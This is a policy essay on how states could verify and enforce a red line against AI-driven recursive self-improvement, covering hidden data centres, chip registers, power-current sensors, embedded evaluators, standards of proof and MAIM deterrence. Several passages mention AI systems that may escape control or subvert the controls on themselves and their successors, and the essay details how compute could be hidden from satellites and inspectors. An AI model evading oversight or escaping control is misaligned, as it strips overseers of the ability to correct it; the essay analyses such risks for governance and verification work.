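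Dan Hendrycks, one of the three people who proposed MAIM, replied a month later in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025). He and Khoja argue that the most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. They also say that a capable state can find out what it wants to know because security at most laboratories is "remarkably lax". They point out that most projections put the time from fully automated research to superintelligence at months to years. They accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM.

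A rival can use the size and heat of data centres to work out where the research happens, and perhaps what to attack, but not whether AI has taken over the research. The argument that lax security would reveal the crossing is stronger, because a spy who could read a laboratory's internal messages might well learn that agents were choosing the experiments. However, security is likely to tighten just as that becomes worth knowing. Anthropic's policy, for example, calls for strong security once AI research crosses the policy's threshold. Safety advocates want such measures to stop thieves from taking dangerous models, but they also keep out the spies on whom a rival would depend for warning.

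### Hidden chips and better algorithms

A state could also do the research at a site its rivals do not know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a data centre can be before outsiders can no longer detect it. Satellites can reliably identify sites that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, because these sites need cooling towers or large chiller plants that are unusual for buildings of that size. A site with 1,000 chips has the kind of cooling equipment found on hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 chips fits into a 12-metre shipping container.

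The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study, in which a computer program found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the figure assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state that tried might conceal between 10,000 and 100,000 chips, though the upper end would be difficult.

There are enough untraced chips for this. Public records link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Many of the other 4.5 million probably have traceable owners too, but Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million would remain unaccounted for.

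Based on the 2025 token counts, the chips needed to run 10,000 AI researchers would fit in a site too small for satellites to find reliably. A determined state might even be able to hide the 23,000 chips in the higher estimate, but experiments on OpenAI's scale would require far more than it could hide. A hidden project would therefore be limited to smaller experiments, and it is still unsettled whether these can predict what will work at full size. If they can, a secret site could make real progress.

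Better algorithms make a project easier to hide every year. If efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year, as Tadepalli estimates, a project that needs 100,000 chips today will need about 10,000 to get the same results in two and a half years. RSI would shorten that time, since automated researchers would mainly work on improving algorithms. A laboratory could go through several rounds of improvement on the chips it already had, without building anything or using more power, so a rival that watched only its hardware would see no change.

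### What inspectors could check

States would learn more if they let each other's inspectors in. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys the ways to do this and judges them on the assumption that a state may spend billions of dollars on cheating.

The simplest method is a chip register. Owners report how many AI chips they have and where, and inspectors count a random sample in person. Cameras then record any movement of the chips. New chips are easier to track than old ones because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced kind. A register limits how much computing power a state can hide, but it does not show how anyone uses the chips.

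On-site inspection can go further if inspectors see the records of what the chips did. A company would list every job, and the inspectors would re-run some of them to check the list. They would then check that the unexplained chip-hours were too few for a forbidden job. Scher and Thiergart expect this to be difficult even for a rule against large training runs, partly because inspectors would have to re-run the jobs on computers that both sides trust not to leak secrets. For RSI, the list would also have to show who thought of each experiment, so inspectors would need the agents' transcripts. They could then plant faulty experiments to test the human reviewers.

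Another approach is to build the reporting into the hardware. Engineers would attach a secure processor to each chip and enclose both in a case that destroys the chip if anyone opens it. The processor could compare the chip's memory with the declared job and report only whether they matched. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found in April 2026 that the devices treaties most need, including meters built into chips and remote off-switches, were still in research and development.

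Inspectors might limit the network between chips, allowing fast connections within groups of 128 chips but only slow ones between groups. The slow connections can carry a model's answers but not the far larger flow of data that chips exchange when training a big model together. This needs only small changes to existing equipment. It would hold back a closed loop, because the company could not easily train large successors. But the AI researchers could keep working, and the company could still run any experiment small enough for one group.

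Inspectors can also test the models themselves, but it is hard to know whether the company has handed over its real model. Some chips have a sealed area that runs only software both sides have approved, which could confirm that the tested model is the one in use. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough to withstand a determined state.

Interviews and whistleblower programmes have long precedent in arms control and need no new technology. An employee knows whether anyone reads proposed experiments before approving them, which no sensor can measure. But automation weakens these methods too, because a laboratory that needs fewer researchers has fewer people who could report a crossing.

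| Method | How ready it is | Which line it could help to check |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Less than a year's work, given political will | Pace, by showing how much progress might come from extra chips |
| On-site inspection, with job records and transcripts | Visits and reading of files possible now, if companies agree; re-running jobs needs a data centre that both sides trust, which engineers have yet to develop | No-human, share and pace |
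| Hardware that reports on workloads | In research and development | None alone, but it could confirm the records behind the share and pace lines |
| Network limits | Small changes to existing equipment | None, but they restrict large training runs |
| Tests of the real model | Simple versions possible, not yet secure against states | Replacement |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Ready now | All four, as far as employees know and will talk |

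### Sensors in 2026

Methods for checking what chips are doing did improve in 2026. In Kimpson (2026), *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, a sensor clamped to the power supply of a single Nvidia chip recorded the current for more than 23 hours. Earlier projects had trained software to recognise forbidden work, which made it easier to fool with disguises that were not in its training data. Kimpson instead trained the software on permitted work and had it flag anything else.

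The chip was allowed to run a model or sit idle, but not to train a model. The system flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches of training, including training disguised in five different ways. When the chip switched between running a model and training one, the system caught all 188 periods of training, with a typical delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

That result is impressive for a sensor that needs no access to the company's software, but it is far from a working inspectorate. The test used one chip and a very small model. The system can also fail without warning if the operator tampers with the recordings it learns from. One false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean more than 11,000 an hour in a cluster of 100,000 chips, so inspectors would have to look for many alarms at once. That approach is reasonable for a large training run but could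 miss a small experiment.

The more basic problem for RSI is that an AI company is allowed both to train and to run models. The sensor can distinguish training from running, but it cannot show whether a running model is answering a customer or designing its successor.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a method that uses a record of the data going into and out of a cluster to help an operator prove that no undeclared work ran there. The method does not require a processor that both sides trust, which removes one of the obstacles that Scher and Thiergart worried about. By design, it does not check whether the declared work was allowed. A company could truthfully declare that it was running 23,000 chips' worth of coding agents and pass the check, whether those agents were helping its researchers or had replaced them.

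### Inspection gives away secrets

Spying may be enough to support an agreement if cheating is easy to spot and not very tempting. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, work out when that is so. Leaving aside the discount that people apply to future gains, a deal without inspectors can hold if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a cheating state succeeds within a given period, and τ is the chance that its rival spots the attempt before it succeeds. S is what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or a war, which is the most the rival can offer as a reward for honesty. G is what the cheating state would gain by succeeding rather than being caught and punished, and k is the cost of cheating. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, and the right side is the expected gain.

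Suppose that λ is 10%, S is 10 and k is 1. If the prize G is 50, the deal holds as long as the rival has at least a 33% chance of spotting the attempt. If G is 100, the rival needs at least an 89% chance. If G is above 110, even certain detection is not enough. These numbers are invented, but RSI looks like a bad case in every respect. A state that expects superintelligence to bring dominance will value the prize very highly. Cheating takes little extra effort, since the chips are already running, and a rival has little chance of spotting it.

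Inspectors would make detection more likely, but they would also learn things that could help their own side in a conflict. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is the main reason arms control is rare. A state has to reveal enough to prove it is honest without revealing so much that it becomes vulnerable, and often no level of inspection does both. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of the period limited only the building of large warships, which states could count through ordinary espionage.

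The trade-off is harsher for AI research than for warships. An inspector who reads a laboratory's experiments learns which ideas worked and can repeat them at home for a fraction of the cost, while counting battleships does not teach an inspector how to build a better one. For this reason, Anthropic would not publish most of METR's best evidence. The trade-off is mildest for chip registers and current sensors, which reveal little about a company's methods but cannot show who is doing the research. Transcripts and interviews can show this, but they reveal the most about the company's methods.

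There are two main ideas for checking a laboratory without revealing its secrets to governments. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system trusted by both sides could inspect the laboratory and report only a verdict, though this depends on AI developing in the right way. Governments would also be relying on an AI to decide whether AI had become too powerful. The other idea is to send human inspectors who tell governments only whether the laboratory has crossed the line. This could start much sooner, but governments would have to decide whether to act on the verdict without seeing the evidence for it.

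## Who would decide that the line had been crossed?

An RSI red line would need someone to establish what happened inside a company, someone to rule on whether it crossed the line, and someone to choose the response. Drug testing in sport involves a similar division of tasks. A laboratory reports what was in an athlete's sample, a panel rules on whether the athlete broke the rules, and the sport's governing body enforces any ban.

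Establishing the facts requires access to the company, ruling fairly requires independence from the company and its rivals, and responding requires authority over the company or the state that hosts it. One body rarely has all three. Anthropic, for example, can readily inspect its own records but is not an independent judge of them. The government of Iceland is independent of Anthropic and its rivals but has no access to those records.

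### The company as its own judge

AI companies currently make these decisions themselves. Anthropic wrote its own threshold for AI research, measures its own progress, judges whether it has crossed the threshold, and chooses the safeguards. In November 2026, METR reviewed one of these judgments and reached a different conclusion.

In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic concluded that AI had not yet doubled the company's earlier pace. This conclusion covered the models that Anthropic had by 15 July, including one kept for internal use. The doubling threshold serves as an early warning and does not require a halt.

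Anthropic expressed less certainty in a private version of the same report that it gave METR. Its central estimate was just below 2, according to Brinsa, and Anthropic thought the true figure was more likely to be below that than above it. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Because it had calculated 1.97 for one leading indicator, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its review, METR found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold, but it agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

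Anthropic and METR therefore hardly disagreed about the facts, and they agreed about the danger. They disagreed about whether to rule that the threshold had been crossed, because Anthropic used its best estimate while METR asked whether a crossing was plausible. The threshold doesn't specify how sure Anthropic has to be, so both could defend their answers.

A judge would also have seen a small step on one measure and a large one on another. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the internal model was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's capability index, or about a month of progress. But on a test of whether it could substitute for the company's researchers, it scored 62.8%, up from 54.8% for Mythos Preview.

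The disagreement was polite because little depended on it. If crossing the threshold had meant stopping work, the gap between 1.97 and 2 would have been worth a great deal of money. Mowshowitz expects companies to change a threshold, or find another way to ignore it, if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects them to act on an obvious danger that their thresholds miss. Anthropic had updated its threshold for AI research shortly before the August ruling. It had good reasons, but a company's ruling is a weak check if the company can change the threshold first. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help oversee the company, could have requested an outside review of the report but did not.

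Companies can still help by reporting themselves. Anthropic's share-sale filing in November was franker about the threshold than its public report in August. The law punishes companies that mislead investors, and a legal duty to report a possible crossing to governments might produce similar frankness. But investors tend to like fast progress, so the filing doesn't show that Anthropic would be as frank if admitting a crossing would halt its research.

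### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access, are better placed to establish the facts independently. The terms they work under improved quickly in 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR under older terms. The reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing.

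Anthropic announced new terms on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It promised METR's team employee-like access and gave up the veto, but kept a right to redact. It also wrote that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate. Anthropic compares the arrangement to having examiners work inside large banks. But bank examiners work for the state and can demand documents by law. Anthropic gave METR more access than METR had expected, but could refuse any of its requests.

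OpenAI followed on 16 November with similar arrangements for four outside organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will study whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. The non-profit laboratory Transluce will check how well OpenAI's own tests catch behaviour such as deception. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* warns that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. The table compares these terms with those METR has at Anthropic.

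| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Eleven weeks | Four months | Six weeks |
| Subject | How much AI speeds up research | Whether models subvert controls | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests |
| What the company can keep out | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results about internal-only models |
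| What the evaluator can tell readers | Whether findings depended on redacted evidence | How redactions affected its conclusions | Which requests OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

These terms would make it hard to prove that OpenAI had crossed the RSI red line. The models that took over the research would probably be internal ones, which Transluce cannot write about. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so only OpenAI would receive the full account.

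Apollo faces a different difficulty because it cannot freely publish what OpenAI employees tell it. Under the rule quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), either OpenAI must formally confirm the information or Apollo must establish it another way. If an employee said that nobody reads the experiments before approving them, a judge would need to know that, but OpenAI could decline to confirm it. Apollo could then report the refusal but, without other evidence, not what the employee had said.

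Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, also complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that "nobody has access to internal Slack", where staff discuss their work. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. That is a reasonable answer for a voluntary pilot, but it would be a poor one from a state accused of breaking a treaty.

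A more serious gap is in what the assessments cover. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* concentrates on alignment, safeguards and monitoring. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. Goodfire, the fourth organisation, will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. None of the four has the task of finding out how much of the research is now done by AI, so they could all do their work perfectly and still not notice that the line had been crossed.

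Evaluators also depend on the companies for access. METR and Transluce take no payment, which helps, but an evaluator that publishes an unwelcome finding may still not be invited back. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned it down. An international body could reduce this dependence by choosing the evaluators, paying them and rotating them between companies.

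### Governments acting alone

A government can legally require a company to disclose information that METR could only request. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz agrees that Congress should see METR's full report. Foreign legislators have had less success. On 27 November the chair of a UK House of Commons committee wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied a week later that it could not provide the unredacted report or the missing information. White broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify.

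The same letter mentions that Dario Amodei had just proposed a legal speed limit on RSI. Such a law would need a judge who could see the evidence that Anthropic withheld from the committee.

The US government has begun to arrange outside audits of AI companies. In September 2026 leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Neither deadline comes with an RSI threshold for the auditors to apply, and the commitments are voluntary. The companies will choose their own auditors, who may be slow to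 deliver a verdict that would set their client's research back a year.

The US government has also shown that it can act fast without an outside judge. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned 19 days later, on 1 July. The government determined the facts, made the ruling and chose the response itself. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) treats the episode as part of a de facto licensing system.

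That speed would be valuable if AI research began to accelerate out of control. But withdrawing a model from customers would not necessarily stop a company from using it for research, so an order aimed at recursive self-improvement would have to restrict the company's internal use of the model. Other countries would also have little reason to trust a US ruling. A US government that fears losing a race to China has an incentive to find that Chinese companies have crossed the line and American companies have not, and the Chinese government has the opposite incentive.

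Rival intelligence services have the same defect, but worse, because they answer to only one side and cannot show their evidence without exposing their sources. Even honest analysts can err in the direction their government expects. In 2004 the US Senate's intelligence committee found that the underlying reporting did not support most of the main pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons. Under MAIM, an analysis like this could lead directly to sabotage. Intelligence would be better used to start an inspection, without settling its result.

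### An international judge

On 21 September 2026, a group of leaders took a step towards an international body that could decide whether the line had been crossed. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

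The published text had 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa and Singapore, and the foreign ministers of Türkiye, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the number of countries at 21. By 24 September, the *Statement on RSI 2026* campaigners counted more than 27 heads of state and government.

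The United States and China, which have the leading AI companies, had not signed at the launch, and neither had the UK, France, Japan or India. Signatories can coordinate their own rules and pool their experts, but they cannot send an inspector to San Francisco or Hangzhou without permission. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the UK's presidency of the G20, which includes the United States and China.

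The leaders set no threshold for RSI and do not mention it by name. They also do not say who would decide that a threshold had been crossed, though someone must decide this before states can meet in response. Negotiators might avoid this problem by letting a small number of members, or the institution's chief inspector, call a meeting on suspicion alone. A needless meeting would cost little more than travel, so the evidence for calling one need not be strong.

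Mark Brakel, of the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the proposal but wanted binding oversight, and asked governments to invest in hardware verification for a future deal between the United States and China. Putting verification first is sensible, because an institution without it would have to base its rulings on what the companies chose to tell it.

Two existing forums could help judge whether the line had been crossed. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025 with 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. The resolution asks them for an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" and draws on existing research. The panel could publish an agreed method for measuring automated research, which would narrow later arguments. But it has no power to enter a company, and its mandate excludes military AI.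 If AI progress had doubled in speed, the year between reports would also contain what used to be two years of progress.

The US-China dialogue has the right members. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026) that the two governments would also set up a channel for AI incidents. An American official who suspected that the line had been crossed in China could ask about it through this channel before anyone considered sabotage. However, if the two governments disagreed about the answer, there would be no third member to break the tie. They could agree in advance on a neutral chair or a list of experts acceptable to both, as companies often do when they choose arbitrators.

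An international body could leave some of the decisions to others. Evaluators could establish the facts, a standing panel could rule on whether the line had been crossed, and governments could choose the response. The International Atomic Energy Agency works similarly, with inspectors who report to a board of states. This division would also confine a company's secrets to the evaluators. If the response needed a vote of the UN Security Council, though, the United States and China could each veto action against their own companies.

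### Waiting for the verdict

METR's conclusion about the models of 15 July appeared on 5 November, 113 days later, when those models were no longer the ones that mattered most. If Anthropic was working at twice its earlier pace, it made as much progress in those 113 days as it would previously have made in more than seven months.

The inquiry itself accounted for most of the delay. METR's staff arrived 28 days after the July cut-off, worked at Anthropic for 78 days, and published 7 days after they left. They were also assessing progress up to October, so a verdict on the July models alone might have come sooner. Anthropic, a less independent judge than METR, took only about a month to reach its own conclusion, since Benzinga was reporting it by 14 August.

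As research speeds up, a company can make more progress during a fixed delay. If governments wanted a ruling before a company made more progress than it used to make in three months, they would have less than three months to decide.

| Pace of progress | Progress during a 113-day inquiry, in months at the earlier pace | Longest inquiry that meets the three-month limit |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the earlier pace | 7.4 | 46 days |
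| Five times | 18.6 | 18 days |
| Ten times | 37.2 | 9 days |

Nobody could negotiate access, hire experts and interview fifteen people in nine days. Evaluators would already have to be inside the company and receiving records continuously. Timing should also start when employees get a new model, rather than when customers do. Brinsa writes that METR found the date of employee access especially useful because a model may already be helping to build its successor before the public knows it exists.

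Even a resident team would need a few weeks for a difficult case. Courts handle such delays with temporary injunctions, which can stop someone from demolishing a building while a judge decides who owns it. A panel could similarly order a company not to start any new large training runs until the panel had ruled. A mistaken order would delay the company by a few weeks, but without an order, the company could finish the disputed model before the ruling.

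### How sure does the judge have to be?

Anthropic and METR reached different answers partly because nobody had fixed a standard of proof. The choice should depend on what each kind of mistake would cost. Let F be the harm from acting against a company that has not crossed the line, M the harm from failing to act against one that has, and p the probability of a crossing. Acting is better when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × F, which means when

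p > F ÷ (F + M)

Different responses require different levels of certainty, as some invented figures illustrate. A needless surprise inspection does little harm. If a missed crossing is 19 times as harmful, inspectors should go in once the probability of a crossing passes 5%. Sabotaging an innocent laboratory, however, could start a war. If that mistake is three times as harmful as holding back from a guilty one, the attacker should be at least 75% sure that the laboratory has crossed the line.

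On simple assumptions, METR's interval implies a 37% to 56% chance that Anthropic had more than doubled its earlier pace.

| Standard of proof | Probability needed | Ruling on a red line at twice the earlier pace |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Say, 10% | Crossed |
| More likely than not | Over 50% | Depends on how the judge reads the interval |
| Near certainty | Say, 95% | Not crossed |

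A sensible treaty would require the least evidence to start an inspection, more to slow or stop a company's research, and the most to use force. A state that demanded near certainty before doing anything would have had no reason even to look more closely at Anthropic in November.

The decision also depends on who bears the burden of proof, which the Beijing scientists put on developers. An earlier METR review shows why this matters. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate, and would probably have disagreed if it had seen nothing else. It was persuaded by its own tests and by the lack of any public reports that the model had automated a major field. Anthropic's report would therefore have failed to meet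 a burden of proof placed on the company, but its accusers could not have proved their case either.

The case for putting the burden of proof on developers is that they hold the evidence. An outsider may suspect that AI is choosing a company's experiments, but the company has the transcripts. The objection is that it is difficult for a company to prove it has not crossed the line, and a rival could exploit this by accusing it repeatedly until its researchers spent all their time answering questions.

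Negotiators could meet both concerns by shifting the burden of proof partway through. The accuser would first have to establish a reasonable suspicion, based on chip records, a whistleblower or an unexplained jump in capability. The company would then have to show the panel that it had not crossed the line, and the panel could count missing evidence against it. The company could keep trade secrets from the public without penalty, provided that the evaluators had seen them. It would be penalized for refusing to show the evaluators how it divides its computing power, a check that Anthropic dropped during METR's assessment.

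## Would a blurred line still deter?

A red line works best if nobody crosses it, because then no panel has to rule on whether it was crossed and no state has to carry out a threat. A threat can keep a rival behind the line only if the rival knows where the line is and a crossing would be detected in time. The rival must also believe the threat and be safe as long as it stays behind the line.

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling explains that "One more step and I shoot" deters only if it also means "And if you stop I won't". An intruder who expects to be shot either way has no reason to stop and some reason to shoot first. Similarly, a government that expected sabotage however it behaved would hide its AI projects and speed them up.

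### Advancing by small steps

Schelling thought threats were most believable at conspicuous boundaries. Nobody in the Cold War doubted that the United States would fight for California, but its promises to fight for distant allies were harder to believe.

Without such a boundary, a rival can advance in steps too small to provoke a response. Schelling's example is a child whose parents tell him not to go in the water. He sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades, and soon his parents are calling him back from deep water. Strategists call this approach salami tactics, because the rival takes one thin slice at a time. As *Salami Tactics* (2021) recounts, Schelling saw both superpowers use it to erode each other's sphere of influence.

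RSI suits these tactics well. If the share of Anthropic's model research that Claude leads rose by two percentage points a month from 26% in September, it would reach 100% in 37 months, and no month would look very different from the one before. A government that had tolerated 58% would struggle to explain why it was starting a conflict over 60%.

Schelling also distinguishes between deterring people from starting something and compelling them to stop. Compelling is harder, because the side making the threat usually has to act first, set a deadline and say how far the other must retreat. A threat against RSI would start as deterrence but turn into compulsion once a company crossed the line, and it isn't obvious what would then count as retreating. The company could switch off its automated researchers in an afternoon, but it could switch them back on just as fast and would keep the better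 models they had built.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known plan for deterrence in AI is MAIM, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that if a rival tried to build AI that could dominate a great power, that power would sabotage the project first, beginning with covert interference and moving to open attack if that failed. Because each side could do this to the other, neither would dare to seek dominance.

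The paper didn't draw a precise line, but Hendrycks soon offered an example: "A fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research". He expected such a project to take months, long enough for a rival to notice and disrupt it. Hendrycks and Khoja exclude AI that merely assists human researchers. But a laboratory could evade a line drawn at "fully" automated research by keeping one employee to approve experiments.

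Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, splits the case for MAIM into three claims, with the United States in the lead and China trying to stop it:

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence (70% likely, in Delaney's view).
- If so, China will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60%).
- If so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (60%).

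Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25%. The figures are one researcher's guesses, but they show how a plan can be likely to fail even if each step is likely to succeed.

### The comparison with nuclear weapons

MAIM's name echoes Mutual Assured Destruction, in which nuclear powers refrain from attacking because the victim could destroy them in return. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work. They judge four to be missing for AI and the other three doubtful. The table lists their objections alongside the replies Hendrycks and Khoja gave in September 2025.

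| What nuclear deterrence relies on | Objection for AI | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| A clear red line: a launch | Progress is gradual, with no single event to respond to | Fully automated research is a usable line, and a line need not be precise |
| Attacks that are easy to see coming | Projects may be hidden, and their abilities hard to judge | Data centres are large, and laboratories are easy to spy on |
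| Certainty about who attacked | AI could disguise the attacker | The risk of sabotage deters even if nobody can trace it |
| Weapons that survive a first strike | Nobody knows whether a victim of AI attacks could hit back | Sabotage comes before a rival has superintelligence, so nobody has to survive a first strike |
| Retaliation that almost certainly succeeds | Sabotage may fail, and companies can rebuild | AI projects are vulnerable now, and protecting them would take time and money |
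| Weapons that cannot launch themselves | AI may escape control | This gives even a country's allies a reason to object to RSI |
| Shared understanding | Few governments think in these terms | Norms adapt: nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930 |

Hendrycks and Khoja are right that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation. But this makes a blurred line a bigger problem for MAIM than for nuclear deterrence. A state that retaliates only has to recognise an attack that has already happened, whereas a state that strikes first has to judge how dangerous a project will become. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr objects that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. He thinks nuclear peace came from each side's inability to gain by striking first, while MAIM relies on a constant readiness to strike first.

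Shared understanding has improved since these exchanges. In November 2026, days before Presidents Trump and Xi met, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* warned that AI could threaten human survival in an "intelligence explosion". According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Trump then announced that the two leaders had agreed on "joint guardrails", but China's record of the meeting adds little detail. The Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Both countries are thinking about the danger, but a company like Zhipu cannot tell from these statements how far it may take self-training.

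### Would a rival believe the threat?

An attack on a rival's AI industry could start a war, so the rival may assume that nobody would launch one. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a 2018 US policy document left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war.

Mazarr and two colleagues at the research organisation RAND, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, had raised further objections in an earlier commentary. They doubted that either country could hit the other's hundreds of AI-related targets without nuclear weapons, or that intelligence on a rival's progress would be good enough to justify a war. Since nobody could be sure when the critical moment had come, each side would grow more suspicious of the other, and the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

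Hendrycks and Khoja answer that governments would be tempted to sabotage each other even without MAIM, so it is better to agree on gradual steps that give a rival time to back down. That is a fair reply to anyone who expects calm without MAIM. But a public threat adds a danger because, as Schelling explains, a state that abandons one commitment makes its others less believable. A government that had promised to respond to RSI would therefore be under pressure to act on evidence it would otherwise have considered too weak.

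The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, doubts that the threat of sabotage would be enough to deter a rival. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) distinguishes denial, which means convincing a rival that its project will fail, from punishment, which means making the rival suffer in other ways. Denial is usually less likely to escalate, but sabotage might only delay an AI project. In the tabletop exercises the essay describes, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, and both continued more slowly. These games are limited evidence, but if sabotage can only delay a project, a state that hopes to dominate the world may accept the delay, and its rival would have to threaten something worse.

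Milder options, such as cyberattacks and covert sabotage, may also stop working. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers deterrence promising but warns that AI projects could become very resistant to both. Missile strikes would then be the only threat left, which the paper calls "a dangerously unstable situation".

The RAND group also argued that a state loses about as much by halting its own AI programme as it would by letting a rival wreck it. If so, the state might as well race and hope to avoid an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of attack still helps, because a racing state has to spend money on protection and may choose less dangerous methods. A red line on RSI alone answers the objection better, because companies that stayed behind the line could keep their ordinary AI business, which a large attack might destroy. A state that crossed the line would therefore risk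 far more than it gave up by holding back.

### Enough evidence, soon enough

Hendrycks and his co-authors hope that the threat of sabotage will help states demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular. A state needs inspections to know whether its rival has crossed the line, but it can get them only by threatening to respond to a crossing it cannot yet detect. Spies could solve this by supplying the first evidence, but the plan would then work only while laboratories are easy to spy on. Delaney therefore lists avoiding the highest level of cybersecurity as a policy that someone who prefers MAIM to an American race might support. Weaker security would also make it easier for criminals to steal the models.

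Deterrence depends as much on when the line is drawn as on access. MIRI objects that waiting until AI systems are ready for recursive self-improvement (RSI) means reacting at the last possible moment, when a rival may have little time left. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the step from RSI to superintelligence to take longer, but add that if they are wrong, the same inspections could support an earlier line.

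*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) gives a way to calculate how much detection is enough to deter cheating. In its model, two countries agree to hold back, and one considers advancing in secret. If inspectors would detect cheating m times a month on average, and the cheating country needs w months to succeed, it escapes detection with probability e^(−mw). With the paper's payoffs and a 12-month window, cheating stops being worthwhile when inspectors would detect it an average of 0.0319 times a month, or about once every 31 months.

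Achieving that would only make cheating no better than cooperating, and a state that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. To cut its chance of success to 10%, inspectors would need about six times as many findings. If RSI shortened the window to three months, they would need four times as many just to keep cheating from being worthwhile, assuming the same payoffs. Each country must also gain more from the agreement than it loses through inspections, or it won't sign.

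### Can ambiguity help?

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a line can deter without being precise. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. Delaney adds that Russia doesn't know precisely which aircraft incursions would lead a NATO country to shoot, but would probably be bolder if it knew that none would. Schelling thought that a country unable to enforce every detail of a commitment might gain from a reputation for sometimes reacting when it didn't have to.

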